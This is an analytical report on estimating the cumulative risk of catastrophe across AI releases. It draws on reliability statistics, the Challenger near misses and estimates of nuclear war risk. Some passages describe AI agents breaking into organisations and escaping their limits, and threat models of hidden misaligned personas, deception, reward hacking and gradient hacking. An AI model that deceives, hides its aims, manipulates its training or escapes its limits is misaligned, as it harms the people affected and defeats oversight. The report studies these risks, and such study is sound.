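Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are largely sufficient for alignment. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and developers must not build very advanced AI. The company considered a wide range of scenarios plausible and gave no probabilities.

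If the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely and carry illustrative risks of 0.01, 0.5 and 5 percent per release, the total risk after 100 releases is 47 percent. Compounding the average per-release risk would instead give 84 percent. Halving the per-release risk in the optimistic scenario lowers that 47 percent total by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for the intermediate scenario and 2.5 for the pessimistic one. This fits Anthropic's view that safety research is most likely to make a large difference in intermediate scenarios.

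A diagram by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, is a common reference for these disagreements. It has five levels of difficulty: trivial, building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, solving P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science), and impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment?* calls alignment's position on this scale a major crux between experts, and guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20 percent of the necessary work.

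Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned but that alignment could easily still be as hard as Apollo. At the start of 2024 he had given probabilities for three ways in which a model could become catastrophically misaligned:

- learning to predict text is enough to create a misaligned model, 5–10 percent;
- later training accidentally favours a misaligned *persona*, one of the characters a model can adopt, 10–15 percent;
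- training on long-term goals in the real world produces agents that seek power and hide their aims, 20–25 percent.

He has since lowered the first to 1–5 percent. He thinks developers have encountered only an easy version of the second problem and have hardly encountered the third. If his other two figures still hold, the chance of at least one of these problems is between 20 percent (if they always occur together) and 45 percent (if they never do). The chance of having none of them is therefore 55 to 80 percent, though AI could still be dangerous for other reasons, including misuse.

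Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that automated audits found less misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in models from four months earlier, and less again in Opus 4.5 two months later. Simple changes to training had nearly eliminated some of the worst behaviour in tests. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what current models produce. He wrote this before Claude and OpenAI models broke into real organisations in the summer of 2026. He does not give a probability for easy worlds either.

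Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher David Dalrymple also finds current models more aligned than he expected, but that his range for existential risk from AI starts at 5 percent. A total like this doesn't show how someone divides the probability between possible worlds. It could mean a 5 percent chance that we are in a world where AI is almost certainly fatal, or a risk of about 0.05 percent at each of 100 releases in every world. After 1,000 releases, the total would still be about 5 percent in the first case but about 40 percent in the second.

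An easy alignment problem also doesn't guarantee a low hazard. Hubinger is confident that developers can manage if they only have to remove bad behaviour that is easy to detect, and he equates this case with the trivial or steam-engine levels of difficulty. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that humanity would probably still die unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. People built steam engines by trial and error, and a developer in a hurry can fail even when the problem is solvable.

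### Whether easy worlds stay easy

In the two-world example, nearly all of the 21 percent risk comes from the hard world, and the total is low only because that world is unlikely. In the hard world, the chance of catastrophe reaches about 50 percent within 14 releases, or about two years at the recent pace of new leading models. Even halving the hazard there would leave a 92 percent risk over 100 releases.

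The argument also assumes that an easy world stays easy as AI becomes more capable. Suppose a quarter of the easy worlds only look easy at first, and carry the same 5 percent risk as the hard world from release 51 onwards.

| | Easy worlds stay easy | A quarter turn hard after release 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total risk after 50 releases | 19% | 19% |
| Average risk at release 51 | 0.10% | 1.3% |
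| Total risk after 100 releases | 21% | 39% |

The first 50 releases go equally well in both cases, so they provide no evidence about which is true. Anthropic similarly warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. This also expresses Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try as a probability.

Hubinger describes how alignment could go from easy to hard as models improve. A weak model can imitate a crude villain from fiction fairly well but cannot convincingly play a superintelligent AI that conceals its aims. As models improve, training that rewards success will favour more capable characters, and a misaligned one among them would be much harder to detect. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* replies that this problem will not get much harder, because misaligned personas come from the training text and are therefore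 at a human level. That may be true of present training methods, but it is less reassuring about Hubinger's third problem, in which long-term training creates a new kind of agent instead of drawing on an existing character.

Leike expects a more gradual change. He thinks developers only need to build a model that they have reason to trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence directly. People could still check its work, and it would help to align its successors. One reader objects that closely related models would make the same subtle errors of judgment, with no independent group to catch them. If so, the difficulty of alignment would remain common to all generations, including the models doing the research.

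Some evidence could show how hard alignment is before a catastrophe happens. *How difficult is AI alignment?* sets out a scale from simple reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how developers score it, to deception and gradient hacking, where it manipulates its own training, and describes what people should expect to observe at different levels. Hubinger proposes building models with known hidden flaws to test whether researchers can detect and remove them, and examining models' internal workings when their behaviour is no longer informative.

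The trend so far only partly supports the assumption that easy worlds stay easy. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. By the break-even rule, this means the hazard rises even if every new model behaves better than the last.

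## What a record of safe releases shows

No AI release has caused a catastrophe so far. If the releases were comparable trials, standard statistics would show that this record justifies less confidence than most people would guess.

### Two simple rules

If p is the risk of catastrophe per release, the chance of n safe releases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 comparable releases without a catastrophe, the risk per release is below about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This means that if the risk were 5 percent or more, a run of 60 safe releases would happen less than one time in 20. The probability that the risk is below 5 percent may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what one believed before seeing the record.

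Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes 300 safe releases, or about 40 years at the recent pace of new leading models. Counting smaller units lowers the bound for each unit but not for the total. The 17 new leading models up to June 2026 give a bound of 16 percent per model, and the 168 models on Epoch AI's index give 1.8 percent per model, but the upper bound on the cumulative hazard, H, is 3 in both cases. At this level of confidence, a clean record rules out only a total risk above 95 percent for the period it covers.

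Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, gives a probability instead of a bound. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n safe releases, the chance of surviving the next m is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With a uniform prior on the risk per release, fifty safe releases give a 98 percent chance of surviving the next one, but only about a 50 percent chance of surviving the next 50. This prior is hard to defend because it puts half its weight on risks above 50 percent per release. It also puts no weight on a risk of exactly zero, so it rules out surviving forever.

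### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess software for nuclear reactors and aircraft also need confidence in systems that have never failed. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from a prior probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Such a system never fails, so the chance of surviving any period, however long, is at least P. The assessor doesn't have to say how likely the various failure rates are if there is a fault, because the method assumes the worst case:

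1. With probability P the risk per trial is zero, and otherwise it is some q above zero.
2. After n safe trials, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of m more as [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].
3. The assessor uses the value of q that makes this chance lowest.

The worst q, which gives the lowest chance of surviving the next m trials, is an intermediate one, because a system with a high q would probably have failed already and one with a very low q will probably survive anyway. When m equals n, that lowest chance simplifies to 2√P/(1 + √P). With P at 50 percent and 50 safe releases, the worst q is about 1.7 percent, and the chance of surviving the next 50 is still 83 percent.

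| Prior, before 50 safe releases | Survive the next 50 | Survive the next 500 | Survive forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace's uniform prior | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| P = 10% | at least 48% | at least 16% | at least 10% |
| P = 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% | at least 50% |
| P = 90% | at least 97% | at least 93% | at least 90% |

The record adds a lot of confidence about the near future but little about the distant future, where the guaranteed figure falls back to P. Strigini and Povyakalo also point out that a pessimistic prior can lead to an optimistic conclusion. The first safe release should be very reassuring to someone who thinks a flawed AI would kill everyone at once, but not to someone who thinks it would strike rarely or wait.

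Much therefore depends on P. For simple software, P can come from proofs and inspections, or from the operating record of earlier similar systems, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues propose in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. Such judgments can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

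Even a little doubt about a system's safety can account for most of its estimated chance of failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 99 percent confident that the chance of failure is below one in 1,000 and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong, so the overall chance of failure could be as high as 1.1 percent. An engineer could reach that 99 percent confidence by running 4,602 tests without a failure, but only if the tests resemble real use and the testers notice every failure.

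In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply the method to self-driving vehicles. They don't expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a complex machine-learning system for public roads is free of faults. An assessor could instead be confident that the system's risk per trial is below some small bound. But then the guaranteed chance of surviving m trials is at most (1 − bound)^m, which falls toward zero as m grows, so there is no long-run guarantee.

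Growing use also shortens the time that a clean record covers. With P at 92 percent, a clean record supports 95 percent confidence that about five times as much further operation will also be clean. A fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles each month will do that much driving in about 1.45 times the length of its record so far. If AI use has always doubled every six months and continues to, it will reach that amount in about 15 months, no matter how long the record is.

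### Why the record transfers poorly to new AI models

These calculations all assume that past and future trials are comparable. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), models with a constant failure rate may suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. Frontier AI developers, however, change both the system and its uses every few weeks.

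An assessor can still use an old record if there is good reason to believe that the new situation is no more dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this reasoning to a vehicle that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. For a new AI generation, that belief is in dispute. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that data from earlier versions probably cannot feasibly support a reliability claim for machine-learning software, because people cannot explain the models well enough.

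Many past models may also have been unable to cause a catastrophe. If only the last ten of 60 safe releases could have caused one, the 95 percent upper bound on risk per release rises from 5 percent to 26 percent. If none could, the record gives no bound for models that can. In the conservative method, P was close to 1 for early chatbots because they could do so little. That was a good reason for confidence in those models, but it weakens as models become more capable.

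### Humanity's long record

Humanity has a much longer record of surviving natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses much the same reasoning as the rule of three. It calculates the constant yearly extinction rate at which the chance of surviving t years falls to 10%, which is 2.3/t. A stricter test lowers that chance to one in a million.

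| Record | Yearly risk likely below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The paper checks these bounds against the extinction rates of other species. The highest estimate it cites for mammals is about one in 560,000 a year, somewhat above the lowest bound in the table but well below the others.

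The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined throughout the record. The genus *Homo* has survived asteroids and volcanoes for two million years, but a new technology has a record of only a few years. The calculation that limits the yearly risk to one in 870,000 for *Homo* allows a yearly risk of up to 44 percent for a technology with four safe years. The actual risk may be lower, but survival alone doesn't rule out 44 percent.

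### Whether survivors can learn from survival

One objection is that a species can never observe its own extinction. For this reason, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* criticises taking reassurance from Earth's survival, and looks for a bound on cosmic catastrophes that is free of this selection bias.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show how selection leads people to underestimate risk. Suppose a large impact had a 50 percent chance of happening, and humans would evolve in every history without an impact but in only a tenth of those with one. Out of 100 histories, humans would exist in 50 without an impact and five with one. They would find an impact in their past in only 9 percent of the histories in which they exist, though its actual chance was 50 percent.

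Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a long record is still informative. If the extinction rate had been very high, the few species that survived to produce scientists would mostly have done so quickly, and their scientists would see a short past. When observers arise through a single chance step, selection changes the bounds on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. But it can remove almost all the evidence if observers need a nearly fixed time to develop, close to the full 200,000 years. They find such a fixed time implausible, partly because modern human behaviour appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it became widespread.

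A record of safe AI releases seems to be evidence about risk, although a sceptic could object that it resembles the fixed-time case, since anyone who examines 50 safe releases has necessarily survived all 50. Unlike a species that never evolved, these people already existed before the first release, so they could have predicted their chances then and had lives to lose. In the earlier example of 10,000 worlds, a fifth of them hard, 98 percent of the worlds that survive 50 releases are easy, so survivors who conclude that they probably live in an easy world will usually be right.

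The sceptic is still right that the record can never include a catastrophe. A forecaster who underestimates the risk will look correct until it is too late to revise the forecast.

### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

NASA flew 24 Space Shuttle missions without losing a crew. On the 25th, Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote that working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

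In a 2011 retrospective analysis, NASA analysts put the risk at about one in ten on the early flights and about one in 90 on the last flights.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| Engineers before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 79% |
| NASA's later analysis of early flights | About 1 in 10 | 8% |

Twenty-four safe flights were likely under both the managers' estimate and the engineers', so the clean record gave little reason to prefer either. It was some evidence against a risk of one in ten, but the upper bound from the rule of three was still about 12 percent. If the later analysis is right, NASA was lucky to reach the 25th flight, though that analysis is only a model. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

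On several flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Managers accepted the damage because those flights had returned safely. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. In one case the gas had eroded a third of the way through a ring, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong.

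### What near misses add

The O-ring damage was also the best warning NASA had. On the evening before the launch, engineers argued for a delay because of the cold. The discussion focused on past flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of 20 at 66°F or above. Challenger launched close to freezing. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley calculated from the earlier launches that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13 percent.

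Near misses help in estimating the risk of catastrophe because they are more common than catastrophes. The risk is the rate of near misses times the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe, plus the risk of a catastrophe without a near miss. Suppose 1,000 comparable deployments produce 20 near misses, and each near miss has a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a catastrophe. Near misses then contribute 0.04 percent to the risk per deployment, whereas the rule of three would show only that the total risk is below 0.3 percent.

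Nobody knows the equivalent of the one in 50 for AI. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, lists near misses alongside tests and field data as evidence about safety. Bishop and colleagues describe near misses as one kind of "leading indicator" and say the main difficulty is working out how these indicators relate to accidents.

Bishop and colleagues also say that safety assessors would ideally count potential accidents as mishaps, not only actual ones. By that standard, the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 probably ended the clean record. In their method, one mishap removes all confidence in future operation because it proves that the system has a fault.

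After a failure, developers may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites an earlier result that it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing. With a uniform prior, 99 percent confidence that the next 46 uses will be free of failures takes 4,602 tests without a failure, or 9,229 tests if one of them fails. Under the paper's own worst-case assumptions, one failure raises the requirement to between about 52,000 and 63,000 tests, and with weaker prior evidence no number would be enough. Caution about repairs is reasonable for AI, since Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems might make the risk go up and down without any lasting decline.

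The Shuttle case suggests what a useful near-miss record for AI would contain:

- **All comparable runs.** The record needs the uneventful runs as well as the near misses, because the link between cold and O-ring damage was clear only when investigators included the undamaged flights.
- **The conditions of each run.** These include the model version, its tools and permissions, and which safeguards were on.
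- **What stopped the harm.** A safeguard that worked as designed is more reassuring than an agent that happened to run out of time.
- **How the developer found out.** Developers could stage incidents and count how many their monitors catch, to estimate how many real ones they miss.
- **What changed afterwards.** The same test on later models would show whether a repair lasted.

Developers would also have to define a near miss before they see the results. Otherwise they could reclassify repeated failures as normal, as NASA did with the eroded O-rings.

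## Estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war

At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and none has used one in war in that time. This record is far longer than AI's, and people have long disagreed about what it shows. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) reports that in 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". He was wrong about the decade, but a more careful version of his argument has the same form as the argument that risk accumulates over successive AI models.

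### Coins, pistols and nuclear roulette

The engineer Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, made that version late in the Cold War. In *Nuclear War*, he begins with a gambler who bets a dollar on a coin toss and doubles the bet after every loss. With unlimited money, the gambler is certain to end up a dollar ahead, and he will almost never need more than thirty tosses, because the chance of thirty wrong guesses in a row is about one in a billion. Hellman then changes the stakes so that the player keeps guessing until a wrong guess kills him. The player's chance of surviving thirty tosses is about one in a billion.

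This game is equivalent to Russian roulette with a two-chambered revolver. More chambers lower the risk of each pull.

| Chambers (one loaded) | Risk per pull | Chance of surviving 30 pulls | Chance of surviving ten years of daily pulls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | One in a billion | Almost 0 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.4% | Almost 0 |
| 600 | 0.17% | 95% | 0.2% |

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy reportedly estimated the odds of war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", which Hellman compares to pulling the trigger once in Russian roulette with a two- or three-chambered revolver. He compares smaller dangers to pulls with many more chambers. These include regional wars that draw in the great powers, attempts by terrorists to build a bomb, and false alarms. The United States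 had 3,703 low-level false alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Hellman says such risks together make nuclear war "virtually inevitable" over a century. He thinks halving the arsenals would not change that, so people have to give up the way of thinking that leads to war.

Most of the estimates below are too low to make nuclear war "virtually inevitable." A 95 percent chance of war within a century requires a risk of about 3 percent a year, and at 1 percent a year the chance is 63 percent. Over unlimited time, war is certain unless the yearly risk falls fast enough. The Strategist's article quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1 percent this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total risk for all time is only about 5 percent. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, similarly suggests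 that the highest acceptable yearly risk might have to decrease over time.

### Hellman's 2008 estimate

Hellman quantified the argument in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) and explained the numbers again in a 2012 course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. A full-scale nuclear war has never happened, so counting past wars gives a rate of zero. He therefore split the path to war into four steps, some of which have happened, and considered only wars that start with a crisis over Cuba.

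| Step | Estimate | Basis | Yearly risk of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An event that could start a crisis | 3 in 50 years | History | 6% |
| The event leads to a crisis | 1 in 3 | History | 2% |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgment | 0.2–1% |
| The use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | Judgment | 0.02–0.5% |

The three events are the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defence in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major Cuban crisis. Each estimate after the first is conditional on the step before it, so the estimates can be multiplied. Over a 78-year life, the final range amounts to a risk of between 1.5 percent and about one in three. Elsewhere, Hellman compares the estimated risk to that of living among 200 to 5,000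 nuclear power plants.

Engineers use the same method for machines. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the example of the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accident until July 2000. That month, a tyre burst, a piece of it ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had already been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. An analyst could have taken these two rates from Concorde's record and estimated the probabilities of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft.

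In the Cuban case, the first split adds less information than it seems to, because the number of initiating events cancels out (3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50). If Hellman had found ten such events and only one crisis, he would have got the same 2 percent a year. He later merged the two steps into a single rate for major crises to reduce the chances of error or bias. That rate is based on one crisis in fifty years, which is statistically compatible with anything from about 0.05 to 11 percent a year.

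The third step depends on whom one believes about 1962. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk of war at up to one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounts both because they did not know two important facts:

- Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. American destroyers forced them to surface with small depth charges, and one captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a torpedo before others talked him down.
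- Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, which several of Kennedy's military advisers were urging.

These are good reasons to think the crisis was more dangerous than Bundy believed, but they don't establish a minimum of 10 percent. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that Kennedy didn't know about the torpedoes either. Both men could have allowed for such dangers without knowing the details, so it is unclear whether the new facts would have changed their estimates. With Bundy's 1 percent as the lower limit, the low end of Hellman's result would drop tenfold, to 0.002 percent a year.

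Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out wars that start anywhere other than Cuba, such as one that grows out of a crisis over Berlin. However, he chose to analyse Cuba knowing that the worst crisis had happened there. Counting crises of that size worldwide still gives only one, so the wider count would not raise the rate.

### One percent a year

Hellman now prefers a simpler method, ruling out yearly rates that seem too high or too low. At 10 percent a year, he calculates, the chance of getting through sixty years without a nuclear war would have been less than one in 500. At 0.1 percent, present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war, which he finds too optimistic. That leaves 1 percent as the nearest power of ten, covering a range from about 0.3 to 3 percent. At 1 percent a year, a child born today with a life expectancy of 85 years would have a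 57 percent chance of experiencing a nuclear war.

The upper limit comes from the historical record, but the lower one rests on judgment. Hellman says that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has asked informally agree with both limits, though this mainly shows that they share his intuition. He gives a better argument for the lower limit in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. One crisis like the Cuban missile crisis in 66 years implies about fifteen in 1,000 years, and at least one of them would probably lead to war.

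The total risk from fifteen crises depends on the risk of each one. It is 99.8 percent at Kennedy's estimate of one in three per crisis, but only 14 percent at Bundy's estimate of one in 100. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent corresponds to about 6 percent per crisis. Anyone who thinks a crisis like that of 1962 is less dangerous than this has no reason to reject 0.1 percent as too low, unless other routes to war make up the difference.

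### Government figures and the record since 1949

ajj (2022), in *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)*, collects US government and related figures and gives the document behind each one. The highest, 10 percent a year, comes from a 1953 article on war damage insurance by Hirshleifer of RAND, a research organisation that advised the military. A 1972 report for the Office of Civil Defense is the source for several estimates from the 1960s and 1970s, including a median of 0.5 percent from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a mean of 2 percent from the Office of Civil Defense itself. In 1983 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a figure of 0.1 percent or less.

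If the yearly risk had been constant from 1949 to 2026, the chance of no nuclear war in those 77 years would be as follows.

| Constant yearly risk | Who has used the figure | Chance of no nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | FEMA, 1983 (as a maximum) | 93% |
| 0.5% | Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1970 (median) | 68% |
| 1% | Hellman, 2020 | 46% |
| 2% | Office of Civil Defense, 1970 (mean) | 21% |
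| 10% | RAND, 1953 | 0.03% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1949 practically rules out a constant yearly risk of 10 percent but barely helps distinguish between lower rates. Suppose someone in 1949 had thought yearly risks of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent equally likely. After 77 years without a nuclear war, they should assign these rates probabilities of about 67, 33 and 0.02 percent. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent is then only twice as likely as 1 percent, although 1 percent implies more than six times as much risk over the next century.

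Even the 10 percent figure could have been right in 1953. If the risk had been 10 percent a year for the first decade from then and 0.1 percent a year after that, the chance of no nuclear war by 2026 would be 33 percent.

Several of the lower figures are not independent estimates. ajj gets one of them, 1.05 percent a year, by spreading a one-in-three chance of war in 1962 over 38 years of the Cold War. The one-in-three chance comes from the same remark by Kennedy that supports Hellman's third step. Another, 0.03 to 0.3 percent, comes from a 2007 report by the Defense Science Board, which judged nuclear war to be 10 to 100 times less likely than nuclear terrorism. A third, 0.24 percent, is ajj's calculation from the ratio of two Coast Guard risk scores. Their rough agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are correct.

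### Terrorism and false alarms

Expert opinion varies even more widely. Scouras tabulates nine individual estimates, of which only Hellman's is a yearly rate for war between states. Kennedy's and Bundy's concern the 1962 crisis alone, and the other six concern nuclear terrorism. Those six range from less than one in a million per attempt, by the political scientist John Mueller, to Garwin's 2007 estimate of 20 percent a year for an attack on an American or European city. At a constant 20 percent a year, the chance of no such attack by 2026 would have been 1.4 percent.

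In a 2005 survey by the office of US Senator Richard Lugar, 79 specialists estimated the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ran from 0 to 100 percent, and only 18 specialists chose the most common range, 1 to 9 percent. No attack happened in those ten years, which rules out only the answer of 100 percent. Scouras concludes that all such estimates are of questionable validity because they differ so much and rest on intuition or simple analysis.

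Inadvertent war, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and retaliates, is easier to break into steps because warning systems follow set procedures. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"*, by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, describes how these procedures change when tension between the United States and Russia is high. A single sensor system can then be enough for a high-confidence warning, and the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action counts as a further sign of attack.

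A false alarm is therefore more dangerous during a crisis, and an estimate that multiplies the average alarm rate by the average chance of error leaves this out. Suppose one serious false alarm occurs each year, and crises take up 2 percent of the time. The chance that the alarm starts a war is one in 10,000 in calm times and one in 100 during a crisis. The yearly risk is then about 0.03 percent, and two thirds of it comes from crises. That share is higher if alarms are also more frequent during crises.

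### Nye's objection to a constant rate

In the Strategist's article, the political scientist Joseph Nye argues that the coin comparison is misleading because it assumes independent tosses. He says human decisions are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. He thinks nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962. Purely accidental wars might fit the coin model, but he considers them rare. He also misstates the arithmetic he is criticising, since a 1 percent chance every 40 years gives an 87 percent chance over 8,000 years, not 99 percent.

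The survival formula already allows for such dependence, but Nye's point is a reason not to use one rate for every year. How much learning lowers the long-run risk depends on whether the lessons of a crisis last. Suppose the first crisis carries a 20 percent risk and each crisis teaches leaders enough to halve the risk of the next. The total risk over all future crises is then about 35 percent. If each new generation of leaders forgets the lesson and the risk stays at 20 percent per crisis, the total risk over ten crises is 89 percent.

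Hellman accepts that the risk has varied enormously. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounts for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. He uses a constant rate for the future because nobody can predict when the next such month will come. This is reasonable for estimating the total risk over a period. Fifty years at 1 percent each carry a total risk of about 39 percent, as do 49 years at 0.2 percent plus one crisis year at one in three. He points out in his handout that the two later events over Cuba are evidence that leaders had not learned enough from the first.

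A lasting trend would be a bigger problem for the assumption of a constant yearly rate, and trends in this risk are hard to recognise. In 2021, Scouras wrote in *Framing the Questions* that the risk of war with Russia had "clearly receded" since the Cold War. Russia invaded Ukraine the next year. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk to Russian roulette and estimated that the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before the invasion and was now pulling it once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, the yearly risk would have risen from about 1.2 to 17 percent, and four years at the higher rate would carry a risk of 52 percent.

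### Cerf's objection to numbers

Vinton Cerf, who co-invented the internet's core protocols, agrees with Hellman that the risk is unacceptable but doubts that calculating it helps. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), he says that mathematical arguments confuse many people, that others can twist an estimate to support whatever they want, and that critics would dispute a high figure. He prefers a comparison that Hellman devised. A man in an explosive vest sits down next to you and says he isn't a suicide bomber, because the only two buttons are in Washington and Moscow. You would get away from him as fast as possible, without first estimating the probability that someone presses a button.

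Hellman replies that words alone can't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Two former US defence secretaries reached opposite conclusions. James Schlesinger expected the country to need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", whereas Robert McNamara said that human fallibility combined with nuclear weapons "will destroy nations". Even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten would help to decide between them. If someone defends 0.1 percent a year as acceptable, other people at least know how much risk they are being asked to accept.

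Cerf also suggests that any risk of global nuclear war above zero is unacceptable, but this doesn't help in choosing between policies that all carry some risk. Measures meant to reduce the risk may be dangerous too. Scouras warns that smaller arsenals could make a nuclear war less destructive but more likely, and that nobody knows whether many proposed measures would reduce the overall risk. In his 2020 comments, Hellman notes that a measure too dangerous to try if the yearly risk were one in a million might be well worth trying if it were 1 percent.

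### How far the comparison with AI holds

Both arguments concern a long series of exposures, but the AI record is too short to rule out even a high rate. It would take about 28 years without a catastrophe to rule out a constant risk of 10 percent a year with 95 percent confidence, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

Nuclear war may be less irreversible than an AI catastrophe. Scouras argues that a nuclear war could kill billions of people and set civilization back by centuries, but that survivors would repopulate the earth. If he is right, nuclear war is not a catastrophe in the sense this report uses for AI, and humanity could face the same risk again.

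Nuclear weapons have also changed slowly compared with AI. Hellman can use a crisis from 1962 to estimate today's risk because the same two countries still threaten each other with the same kind of weapon, though critics question whether such old evidence is still relevant. For AI, even evidence from two years ago concerns models that developers have since replaced several times.

The causes of failure differ too. In a nuclear crisis, each side's leaders know that a war would probably destroy their own country. According to Nye, even the slightest prospect of nuclear war deterred Kennedy, despite the large American advantage in weapons. This fear makes leaders more careful when the danger is greatest. It gives no comparable protection against a model that acts harmfully because of a flaw in its training, especially if the developer hasn't noticed the flaw. The closest parallel to deterrence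 in AI is fear among developers and governments. The pauses after the incidents of 2026 resemble the caution that Nye describes after 1962, and in both cases it is uncertain how long the caution lasts.

Near misses may be more useful for estimating AI risk, because developers can log them as they happen, whereas Americans learned of the Soviet nuclear torpedoes only forty years after the crisis. But even if developers measured the rate of escapes by AI agents well, the later steps in Hellman's method would still be a matter of judgment. If agents seriously escape their limits ten times a year, and the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe is between one in 100,000 and one in 100, the yearly risk is between 0.01 and about 10 percent. More data on escapes would do little to narrow this range, and a new model could change both the escape rate and the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe.

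## Models of when to take the next step

People who agree on how risky the next AI system is can still disagree about when to launch it. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but it also delays the benefits while other dangers continue. Several models calculate the best time to launch, and their results range from immediately to decades from now.

### The marginal condition for waiting

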